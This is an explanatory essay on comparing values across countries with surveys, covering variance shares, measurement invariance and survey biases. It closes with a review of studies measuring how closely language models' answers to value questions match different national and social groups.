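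The two invented countries show how averaging has this effect. Suppose all towns in a country have the same true mean, and a survey interviews 100 people in each town. The variance of town averages within a country is then only 1/100, or 0.01, while the variance between the countries is still 0.0625. Countries now account for 0.0625/0.0725, or 86 percent, of the variation between town averages, compared with 6 percent of the variation between individuals, even though people's answers are the same.

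The increase comes partly from arithmetic, but it also depends on how much towns within a country differ. If the true means of towns within a country also had a variance of 0.0625, nations would account for only 46 percent of the variation between town averages. The finding that nations account for most of it therefore suggests that towns in the same country are fairly similar. It doesn't show that the people in those towns are similar, because averaging removes the differences between them.

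It is less clear whether nations make their people's values more alike. People in a country share schools, laws, media and economic conditions, and any of these could produce the clusters. A survey that interviews each person once can show that compatriots resemble each other, but a better test would follow migrants to see whether their values move towards the average of their new country.

Other research suggests that religious groups have more influence across borders than the gravitational picture implies. In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) found that members of a world religion share cultural traits even when they live in different countries. People who had the same religion and the same level of commitment to it were more alike, both within and across countries, than people who did not. Religion's influence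 may still explain only a small part of all variation.

The 13.36 percent that Desmet and colleagues report for religious groups is harder to call negligible. Religiosity is one of the main dimensions in their American data, so the figure may be partly due to members of religious groups being more religious than people who belong to none. Desmet and colleagues measure how much religion explains within a country, whereas Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov measure how much it adds to what nations explain.

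### What a national mean represents

Both sides could accept every number in the two-country example, but they would disagree about whether 6 percent or 86 percent describes how much nations matter.

Fischer and Schwartz treat values as belonging to individuals, so for them a national mean describes a country well only if its people are close to it. Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov treat the mean as a measure of a social environment that everyone lives in, including people who reject its values. An atheist in Georgia has to deal with religious relatives, employers and politicians, so the national mean reflects part of the atheist's life even though it is wrong about the atheist's own beliefs. *Comparative culturology and cross-cultural psychology* describes these approaches as separate research traditions, one that studies how culture shapes individual minds and another, pioneered by social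 psychologist Geert Hofstede, that studies differences between societies.

Which figure to use therefore depends on the purpose. The share for individuals is the right one for guessing what a particular person values, and it shows that nationality is usually a poor guide. The share for towns or regions is more useful for predicting what kind of place someone will find if they move to another country.

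Some of the variation between individuals in a country is noise, such as a carelessly ticked box on a questionnaire, but some is real disagreement, such as a Pole's firm support for abortion rights. Treating all of it as noise therefore goes too far. Averaging the survey answers removes both kinds, and an analyst can't tell from the average how much of each there was.

### Which questions divide countries most

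The share of the difference that lies between countries can change more with the choice of questions than with the choice between schools of thought. Palikot and colleagues calculated this share for 243 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which had 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. Twenty judges, all graduates from English-speaking countries, sorted many of the questions into subject areas.

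The second column of the table shows the results for some of these areas. To illustrate them, the last two columns show what two equally large countries would look like if they produced the same share, again assuming bell curves.

| Subject | Between-country share | Overlap of two countries | Chance that a random person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 75% | 67% |
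| Economy | 13% | 70% | 71% |
| Migration | 17% | 65% | 74% |
| Corruption | 17% | 65% | 74% |
| Religion | 26% | 55% | 80% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 50% | 83% |

The share of variation that lies between countries is more than three times as large for questions about sexuality as for questions about science. It averages less than 10 percent for questions about the qualities children should learn, which are closer to broad values. The share never exceeded 50 percent on any single question, so differences within countries were always at least as large as differences between them. The cultural map makes countries look more distinct because each axis combines several questions, which removes some individual variation.

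Palikot and colleagues found that the share of differences that lies between countries is extremely low for the importance of family and very high for the importance of religion. Respondents rate both on the same four-point scale, so the answer format can't explain the gap.

Countries can differ even more on a contested moral question than on the average question about the same subject. Equaldex has figures for thirteen European countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable. For a yes-or-no answer, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. If each country counts equally, the variance of the national shares is 0.097 and the total variance is 0.230, so about 42 percent of the variance lies between countries. The share is this high partly because the thirteen countries include some of the most and least accepting in Europe. But many of the same countries took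 part in the study by Magun and colleagues, where people's broad values overlapped so much that every value class appeared in every country.

Abstract goals probably divide countries less because, like Schwartz's portraits, they leave out the details that people argue about. Palikot and colleagues suggest a related explanation from evolution. Children everywhere need care, so people everywhere value family, but evolution leaves more room for different views about gender roles and sexuality. They also suggest that older areas of life, such as religion, have had more time to diverge, and that areas shaped by many factors vary more. They came up with all three explanations after seeing the results, and none fits every subject.

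A high share of difference between countries doesn't always indicate a difference in values. Questions about corruption are partly about what happens in the respondent's own country, and corruption is more common in some countries than in others. Two people who condemn bribery equally can give different answers because only one of them has to pay bribes.

The results also depend on which countries are included. Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, bringing the total to 88 countries and 147,260 respondents. For the questions in both datasets, the new results correlated at only .60 with those from the smaller set. Answers to a question can differ widely across the world but little within Europe, or the reverse, so they preferred the smaller set, in which Western countries have less weight.

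The paper classes the share of variation between countries as high if it is above 15 percent. By that standard, country matters a great deal for views on sexuality, though 69 percent of the variation in those views is still within countries.

Countries can also differ greatly in their institutions when the between-country share is small. Suppose that in the two invented countries, everyone who rates tradition above 4.25 supports a ban on shops opening on Sundays. About 40 percent support it in the first country and 60 percent in the second. If both hold a referendum, only the second gets the ban, although the between-country share is just 6 percent. In each country, about four in ten people live with a result they voted against.

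## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

When researchers asked Mexicans how proud they were of their country's social security system, many thought the question was about violence. Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits, and Spaniards of health care. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) cites these findings from a study of five countries. A difference in pride between these countries could simply mean that people were rating different things.

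Researchers can compare national averages only if the questions have measurement invariance, meaning they measure the same thing in the same way in every country. Researchers can test for this when a survey asks several questions about the same value. Value scales often fail the strictest version of the test, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### A model of how people answer

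The tests assume that an answer depends on the person's underlying value, which nobody can observe directly:

y = ν + λη + ε.

Here y is the answer and η is how strongly the person holds the value. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept ν is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on the value. The error ε covers everything else, such as a misread question. Errors largely cancel out across many people, so a country's mean answer is roughly its intercept plus the loading times its average value.

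Suppose people in two invented countries value tradition equally, with an average of 4, and the loading is 0.8 in both. The translation in country B uses a milder word for "tradition", which raises the intercept from 0.5 to 0.9. The mean answers are then

country A: 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7

country B: 0.9 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.1.

Country B looks 0.4 points more traditional than country A, and interviewing more people would only make this false difference look more certain. A difference in intercepts can also hide a real difference in values. If people in country B valued tradition half a point less than people in country A, both countries would have a mean of 3.7.

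With only one question, an analyst can't tell a different intercept from a different value. With four questions, if country B scores higher on one and the same on the other three, the difference suggests a problem with that question. But if something raises all four answers by a similar amount, the result looks the same as a real difference in the value. So although the tests can show that answers aren't comparable, passing them doesn't prove that the answers are comparable.

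### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions measure which value | nothing yet |
| Metric | also the loadings | how strongly the value is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | also national averages of the value |

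Comparing relationships across countries requires equal loadings. Suppose older people value tradition one point more than younger people in each of two countries. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the two age groups' answers differ by 0.8 points in the first and 0.4 in the second. Age then seems to matter twice as much in the first country, although it matters equally in both.

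Researchers fit the model to all countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then making the loadings equal, and finally making the intercepts equal too. At each step they check how much worse the model fits the data. A common measure is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers usually accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

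Survey data rarely pass the scalar test in full, so some researchers accept partial invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts for at least two questions per value. A few studies found that this is not enough for a fair comparison, but Pokropek and colleagues found in a detailed simulation that it is enough under various conditions.

### The Schwartz portraits

*Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's ten values. It used answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries in the first round of the European Social Survey.

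The model could not separate all ten values. The researchers had to merge three pairs because the answers were so closely related, leaving seven values: power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The merged values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the result fits his theory, but it suggests that two or three portraits per value are too few for fine distinctions. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz also note in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that early factor analyses of the short questionnaire separated the ten values poorly. According to Davidov and colleagues, Schwartz's longer questionnaires do distinguish all ten.

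The model with seven values passed the first two levels, with a CFI of 0.91 whether the loadings were free to differ across countries or held equal. But to reach this fit, the researchers had added five links between portraits and values that the original model did not include. They chose these links after looking at the data, so the structure needs confirmation in new samples.

The portraits failed the scalar test. When the model required equal intercepts across countries, the CFI fell to 0.82, a drop about nine times the usual tolerance. Davidov and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare how values relate to attitudes across the 20 countries, but should not compare the averages of all seven values across all 20. A finding that, in every country, people who score high on universalism are more favourable to immigration is therefore safer than a ranking of countries by average universalism.

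Smaller groups of countries can still be comparable. For Denmark and Spain, the model fit acceptably once the researchers allowed five of the 21 intercepts to differ. On the six-point scale, Spaniards valued security 0.91 points more than Danes and power and achievement 0.42 more, while Danes valued hedonism 0.40 more. But a country that is comparable with one country may not be comparable with others. Denmark was also comparable with Belgium on all seven values, yet Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five, presumably because small differences that are tolerable in two comparisons can add up in a third.

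### The World Values Survey scales

The World Values Survey scales did worse. Alemán and Woods (online 2015, print 2016) tested both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map and Welzel's index of emancipative values. Seminar slides from LCSR (2015), a social research laboratory at Russia's Higher School of Economics, summarise their result as "poor fit, non-invariance" for all these scales. Poor fit is a more basic problem than unequal intercepts because it means the assumed structure doesn't describe people's answers well.

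The slides list two other researchers who found the scales non-invariant, Hermann Dülmer for the map's axes and Kirill Zhirkov for emancipative values. Maksim Rudnev tried a similar analysis with Dülmer. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) reports that the countries differed so much that his models never converged, meaning that the computer couldn't settle on a solution.

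How well a question measures a value can also change over time. In an analysis on the LCSR slides, the question about teaching children independence had a loading of 0.55 in the third wave of the World Values Survey, 0.40 in the fifth and 0.47 in the sixth. The mix of countries also changed, so this doesn't prove that people came to understand the question differently.

The pattern on the cultural map remains despite these failures, because Inglehart and Welzel built its axes from national means, whereas the tests examine how individuals answer. Countries with happier people may also have more people who sign petitions, even if happy people within each country are no more likely to sign one than unhappy people. In that case, the map can still describe differences between countries well, but it is less clear that "self-expression" is a single value that individuals hold.

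### Approximate invariance and alignment

The standard test requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal, which is hard to achieve across 50 countries and dozens of translations. Two newer methods allow some differences.

Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that most differences between countries are close to zero. For example, the analyst may assume in advance that differences in an intercept have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should lie within 0.2 points of zero. The method works well when many small differences cancel out. The intercept difference of 0.4 in the invented example would be too large for it. When a difference is that large, the method pulls the unusual intercept towards the average and distorts the other estimates.

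The results also depend on how much the analyst lets the model's parameters differ between countries. Leitgöb and colleagues cite research on willingness to make sacrifices for the environment in 30 countries, which found that this choice can affect the ranking of countries even when the model fits well.

By this method, the emancipative values index as a whole is not comparable across countries or culture zones, but its questions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce form a scale that is. Countries have moved apart most on questions like these, and because the scale is comparable, the divergence is less likely to come from a faulty one.

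Alignment, the other method, first estimates each country's loadings and intercepts separately. It then searches for the national averages that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across countries and only a few very different. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each difference x between countries adds roughly √|x|.

Suppose country B scores 0.4 points higher than country A on one of four questions and the same on the other three, and all loadings are 1. A simple average of the four answers would put country B 0.1 points ahead. Alignment compares the possible explanations:

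| Assumed difference in the value | Intercept differences left over | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.50 |

The alignment method selects the first explanation, in which people hold the value equally and one question is faulty. But if three of the four questions were faulty in the same way, the method would treat the only sound one as faulty and produce a false difference of 0.4. As a rule of thumb, alignment works if fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts are unequal, although in simulations it sometimes works with half of them unequal.

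Both methods also assume that most countries are alike, which may be wrong if people in each culture zone understand the questions in their own way. Leitgöb and colleagues also describe methods for finding groups of countries within which the answers are comparable.

### The case against the tests

Welzel rejects the verdict on his index. In his reply, which Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel accuses critics of caring too much about "internal coherence", or how closely the answers to an index's questions are related. He thinks an index should be judged instead by its "external linkages", or its relationships with the things it ought to predict.

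He starts from a different idea of what an index is. The standard, reflective model treats answers as reflections of an underlying value, so people who hold the value strongly should score high on all the questions. In a formative index, the parts define the concept. Social status, for example, may combine income, education and occupation. A lottery win raises someone's income without raising their education, but that doesn't make the index faulty. If the index of emancipative values is formative, support for gender equality and tolerance of divorce can both count towards it even if the two are only loosely related in some countries.

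*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) adds that tests often fail for an arithmetic reason. Survey scales have a lowest and a highest answer, so when a country's mean is close to either end, answers have less room to vary together and the correlations between questions are weaker. According to the European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?*, the abstract of a talk by Welzel, this makes an index look less coherent in such countries even if it works equally well there.

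An invented example with two yes-or-no questions shows the effect. In one country, 50 percent of people accept abortion and 60 percent accept divorce. In another, 2 percent accept abortion and 12 percent accept divorce. In both, everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, so the answers are as consistent as they can be. Yet the correlation between the two answers is 0.82 in the first country and 0.39 in the second. An analyst might conclude that people in the second country understand the questions differently, when they are just more conservative.

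### The response from Meuleman and colleagues

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and ignore how much harder this makes it to validate an index. If the answers to an index's questions don't have to be related, weak correlations between them can never show that a question doesn't belong.

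They also point out that statisticians have models for answers in ordered categories. Such a model assumes, for example, that people have a more or less favourable view of abortion and say yes once that view is favourable enough. Under this model, the underlying views would be perfectly correlated in both invented countries, because everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The narrow range of the scale is therefore a reason to use a better model, not necessarily to drop the test.

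Their third objection, the most damaging to Welzel's alternative, is that an index can predict other facts about countries because of the same bias that makes its scores incomparable between countries. Suppose people in ten democracies and ten dictatorships value free speech equally, at 7 out of 10, but respondents in the dictatorships are afraid to say so and answer 6. The index then predicts perfectly which countries are democracies, although support for free speech is the same in all twenty. Meuleman and colleagues use two examples of their own to show that a lack of invariance can substantially distort conclusions.

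Another commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, takes a position between the two. It agrees that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but uses simulations, earlier research on intelligence and answering habits, and World Values Survey data to show that bias can affect the relationships an index is supposed to have. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors reply to both commentaries with a mathematical proof and an example of how differences in means produce failed tests.

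Both sides are right about the limits of the other's evidence. A failed test doesn't prove that people in different countries understand the questions differently, especially if almost everyone in one country gives the lowest answer. But an index may predict which countries will democratise without measuring values equally well everywhere, which would make it a poor basis for saying that Swedes value autonomy ten points more than Romanians.

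The argument about weak correlations could explain much of the trouble with comparing emancipative values across countries, since very few people in some countries accept homosexuality or abortion. It is less convincing for the Schwartz portraits, which passed the test of equal loadings but failed the test of equal intercepts.

### Translation

A translation can shift a country's answers if its wording sounds more or less attractive than the original. Survey teams try to prevent this by having two translators work independently and then discuss their versions with a reviewer. The teams then test the resulting translation on respondents.

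Even a correctly translated term can bring different ideas to mind in different countries. Researchers asked 3,695 people in six countries what they understood by "civil disobedience". People in Canada and the United States associated it with violence, but people in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. A survey that used the term would probably understate how much North Americans support peaceful protest that breaks the law. Leitgöb and colleagues note that researchers have studied the effects of language on invariance less often than the effects of scales or interview methods, so it is hard to say how large such errors usually are.

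### Extreme and middle answers

Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle. A habit of choosing extreme answers pushes a country's mean away from the midpoint, which makes the country look more accepting or more disapproving than it is. On a ten-point scale, where the midpoint is 5.5, if the habit increases every distance from the midpoint by 20 percent, a true mean of 7.5 becomes 7.9 and a true mean of 3.5 becomes 3.1. The gap between the two countries grows from 4 points to 4.8. A preference for middle answers shrinks the gap.

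Researchers subtract each person's average answer from their responses to the Schwartz portraits, but this doesn't correct for a preference for extreme or middle answers. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out the way people use the answer scale as the reason for the broad agreement they found, but people in two particular countries may still use the scale differently.

### Interviews and web questionnaires

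People may be more candid in a web questionnaire than with an interviewer, so a country that switches from interviews to web questionnaires can seem to become less tolerant of immigrants. Where homosexuality is taboo, the switch could make a country seem more tolerant of it, since respondents may find it easier to express acceptance in private.

The evidence is mixed on whether answers collected with and without an interviewer can be compared. Two studies without random assignment found scalar invariance between the two methods, but experiments found that it failed. The experiments deserve more weight because, without random assignment, people who answer online may differ from those who choose an interview. One experiment, by Klausch and colleagues, found that paper and web questionnaires were comparable with each other but not with interviews. A failed invariance test doesn't show how many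 points switching methods adds or removes, so it can't be used to correct a trend.

The method may also have affected the test of the Schwartz portraits. Most respondents filled in the portraits with an interviewer present, but almost all Finns and Swedes, and half of Norwegians, returned them by post. Some of the differences between these countries and the others could come from this rather than from language or culture.

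### Low response

People who refuse an interview can bias a national mean if their values differ from those of people who agree to one. The error is

bias = share who don't respond × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents).

Suppose respondents average 6.5 on a question about trust and non-respondents would have averaged 6. If 60 percent of people don't respond, the survey overstates the national mean by 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 points. If only 20 percent don't respond, it overstates the mean by 0.1 points. Two countries with equal trust but with these two non-response rates would therefore appear to differ by 0.2 points. Non-respondents may well be less trusting, since people who distrust strangers are probably less willing to let an interviewer in for an hour.

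A low response rate alone doesn't show how large the bias is. If the people who refuse have the same values as those who take part, there is no bias even at a response rate of 20 percent. When there is bias, weighting usually removes only part of it.

### Caution under authoritarian rule

In an authoritarian country, respondents may praise the government or deny having signed a petition because they fear the authorities will see their answers. Such answers make the population look more content and more obedient than it is. If the government promotes traditional morality, people may also overstate their disapproval of homosexuality. Caution may also be one reason Russians rate their country's democracy so highly.

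An invariance test may detect cautious answering if it affects only some of the questions about a value. If it affects all of them about equally, the result will look like a real difference between countries.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much caution affects answers. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the president". If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60 percent support the president. If 75 percent say so when an interviewer asks directly, caution may account for the other 15 points. But with 600 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 60 percent plus or minus 10 points, so the method can detect widespread caution but not a bias of a few points.

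## How closely language models' answers match those of different populations

When researchers put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent language models, the answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians. Many people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use language models to produce their text, for advice about family, work or politics, so it matters whose values the answers resemble. Researchers can measure this with value surveys by putting the same questions to a model and to thousands of people.

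### From survey answers to an alignment score

The researchers send the model a prompt containing the survey question and its answer scale, and record the number it returns. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they send each prompt several times and use the most common answer. They then measure how far this answer is from each respondent's.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, use this formula for one person and one question:

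score = 1 − |p − m| / R.

Here p is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of answer options. If a model answers 5 on a ten-point question and a person answers 8, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A person's alignment score is the average of their scores over all questions, and a country's score is the average over its respondents.

The score never falls to 0, because a model and a person who choose opposite ends of a ten-point scale still get 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. The score also ignores whether a person's answer is above or below the model's. If the model answers 5, a person who answers 3 and a person who answers 7 both score 0.8, although their answers are further from each other than from the model's. Two countries with the same alignment score can therefore have quite different values.

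### The first studies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers with those of American poll respondents. The models' answers were least like those of people who were over 65, were widowed or attended religious services very regularly, according to the research review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025).

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They used 353 questions from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). When the prompt was in English and named no country, the answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several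 European and South American countries. Naming a country could bring the answers closer to those of its people, but the researchers warned that this could produce stereotypes. Translating the questions did not consistently bring the answers closer.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions used for the Inglehart-Welzel map. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for over 70 percent of countries, according to *Measuring the Machine*, but worsened it for some of the others.

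These models are now several generations old. Except for the American one, the early studies mostly compared models with whole countries, so they could not show whether a model matches rich Poles better than poor ones. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment and found that many did not clearly define whose values or judgements they meant.

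### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman and colleagues compare models with individuals, using round 11 of the European Social Survey, for which interviewers questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Their 47 questions include the 21 Schwartz portraits. The others cover trust, income differences, gay rights, gender equality, climate change, obedience in children and European unification.

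The ten models come from OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, in English and without further instructions. To compare all ten on the same basis, they kept only the questions that every model answered at least once.

| Model | Mean alignment score | Refusals and invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 20.8% |
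| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 12.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 4.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 | 9.5% |

The third column covers all the questions, including those that the researchers later left out.

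Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 scored slightly lower than their predecessors. A developer's home country doesn't explain the scores, since Mistral's two products differ by more than 0.12 points.

The scores are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. When the researchers resampled each model's 20 answers, the most common answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 items for DeepSeek V4, but on only 4 for Claude Opus 4.6. This changed the overall scores, but the differences between groups of people stayed nearly the same, so those differences are the study's main evidence.

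### Whose answers the models match best

Scandinavian and central European countries have the highest average scores across the ten models, and some Balkan and Baltic countries have the lowest. The last column of the table converts each score gap into points on a ten-point question.

| Groups compared, higher score first | Gap in alignment score | On a ten-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.9 points |
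| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.5 points |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.4 points |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.1 points |

The gap in scores between Sweden and Bulgaria is wider than the gap between groups within any of the 15 social characteristics. Scores are higher for people who are richer, more educated, in white-collar jobs, interested in politics or not religious. Muslims have the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below average.

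People on farms and in the countryside match the models better than people in big cities do, so the models don't simply match privileged urban professionals best. The people who spend the most time online and those who spend the least both match the models better than average. Whether the young or the old match better varies by model.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights could explain the religious gap, since most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favour of equal rights. This would also help explain the order of countries. On the same kinds of questions, the Protestant West is furthest from the Orthodox East, and the gap between them has grown since 1990.

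Part of the gap between countries could come from the questions, because the models answered in English while Swedes and Bulgarians answered in their own languages. Wightman and colleagues consider the concepts stable enough across countries, citing tests of measurement invariance by Davidov and colleagues and by Alemán and Woods. That is a generous reading of the tests, because the portraits failed the scalar test and the World Values Survey scales fitted poorly.

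### Country and social position

Wightman and colleagues tried to predict individuals' alignment scores from country alone, from the 15 social characteristics, and from both. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models. These figures are essentially between-country shares of the variation in alignment scores instead of answers. Most are close to the 17 percent that Palikot and colleagues found for questions about migration.

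For every model, country explained at least about as much of the variation as the 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together explained the most, from 27.8 percent of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variation was therefore among people from the same country with the same social characteristics.

The researchers also used a method that lets a characteristic matter more in one country than in another. Religion, for example, might matter more in Poland than in Sweden. This method predicted the scores only slightly better, so the gaps between social groups seem to be similar across Europe.

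When the comparison uses only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country explains much less than before for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and much less than social characteristics do. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear exception. The general pattern is what one would expect if people's broad values differ less between countries than their views on gay rights or the European Union do. Wightman and colleagues note that both sides in the dispute over national culture can find support in their results.

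The choice of questions therefore affects which populations a model appears to serve poorly. A Swede and a Bulgarian who both care deeply about other people's welfare may get similar scores on the portraits, even if they disagree about whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt. A developer who looked only at the portraits would miss that disagreement.

### Adjusting for who lives in each country

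Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria only because it has more people with the characteristics that go with high scores. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and the other characteristics. The weight for each person is

weight = survey weight / estimated chance that someone with these characteristics lives in this country.

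Suppose two Swedes have the same survey weight, but the estimated chance of living in Sweden is 20 percent for people with the first one's characteristics and 4 percent for people with the second one's. The second Swede then counts five times as much, because people with those characteristics are rarer in Sweden than in the whole sample.

The gaps between countries hardly changed. The standard deviation of the country scores fell by 1 to 8 percent for nine of the models and by 15 percent for Mistral Large. If social composition explained the gaps, the country scores should have moved much closer together.

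However, reweighting can't make up for people who are missing from a sample. Hardly any Swedes are Orthodox and hardly any Bulgarians are Protestant, so the countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination after reweighting. Denomination has the widest gap of all the social characteristics, so it could account for more of the difference between countries than the result suggests. The estimate for Israel also depends on how the researchers treat people with very low estimated chances. Israel's score is about 0.02 below average before the adjustment. It is close to average after one version of the adjustment but stays lower after two others.

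### Other languages and other perspectives

English prompts may make a model look more Western than it is for users such as Bulgarians, who would normally write to it in their own language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tests the effect of language in 11 countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, Egypt and Japan. The researchers asked ten models available in 2024 and early 2025 a total of 63 questions, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede.

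In some prompts, written in the local language, the researchers asked how "a human" would answer. In others, written in either the local language or English, they asked how a person from a particular country would answer. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers repeated each prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 answers.

Both the language of the prompt and the country it named changed the models' answers, but the answers remained biased throughout towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The Chinese, American and European models all showed this bias. Naming a country improved the match with its population's answers more than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

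On some questions that divide countries sharply, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The table shows the coefficient of variation across countries, which is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. A higher number means countries differ more.

| Question | People | Models, local language | Models, country named in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
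| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Average of 39 questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On average, the models' answers varied almost as much from country to country as people's did. When only the language changed, their answers on homosexuality varied just a sixth as much, because the models gave accepting answers in nearly every language.

Naming a country in the prompt sometimes produced caricatures. Asked for an ideal job as a Dutch person, Google's Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Meta's Llama, asked to reply as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

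Newer models may be better at placing countries on the cultural map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the map's ten indicators for 40 countries. The models do well at locating countries in the latest survey but poorly at tracking how their values have changed. A model might, for example, assume that a country has steadily become more liberal when its surveys show that the trend reversed.

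A model can place a country correctly without sharing its values by default. A well-read Swede may be able to predict how Bulgarians would answer and still give a Swedish answer when asked for advice. The newest evidence on default answers looks much like the oldest. The models that Wightman and colleagues tested still answer most like people in north-western Europe.

### Models that choose the middle

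A model can get a high alignment score by avoiding strong answers. Suppose people's answers to a ten-point question are spread evenly from 1 to 10. The formula then gives these average scores:

| What the model does | Average alignment score |
|---|---|
| always answers 5 | 0.75 |
| answers at random | 0.67 |
| always answers 10 | 0.55 |

If people's answers were spread evenly across the scale, a model that always answered 5 would score almost exactly 0.745, the highest score in the European study, and random answers would score higher than six of the ten models did. Real answers are not spread evenly, so these comparisons are only a rough guide, but they show that a score of 0.6 or 0.7 does not indicate substantial agreement.

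Wightman and colleagues checked whether a preference for the middle of the scale affects their results. Mistral Large and one of the Claude models often choose the middle. The Claude model is identified as Opus 4.7 in the main text but as Opus 4.6 in the appendix. The researchers also calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. It matches some groups better than others because those groups give fewer extreme answers, but the pattern differs from that of the real models. They conclude that a preference for the middle does not explain the main findings, though it may contribute to some of the gaps between groups.

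The score has the same weakness when a country is divided, since a compromise can score the same as an answer that takes one side. If half of the country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 10, a model that answers 5 scores 0.55 on average. So does a model that answers 1, although it agrees completely with one half and not at all with the other.

Some researchers therefore compare the full range of a model's answers with the full range of people's answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for four models and 101 World Values Survey questions. But even a perfect match on every question can be misleading. Suppose half of a country's people accept both abortion and divorce, and the other half reject both. A model that answered each question yes or no at random would match both percentages, but half of its simulated people would accept one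 and reject the other, which nobody in that country does. Williams, Weeber and colleagues warn against treating a high score on one such measure as genuine alignment in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

### Refusals and published results

The European study compares all ten models on the same questions, so if one model refuses to answer a question, the study drops that question for all ten. This removed eight of the 53 items (47 questions, three of which had three versions each). Most of the eight concern controversial topics or particular institutions. One asks where respondents place themselves between left and right, and another asks how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

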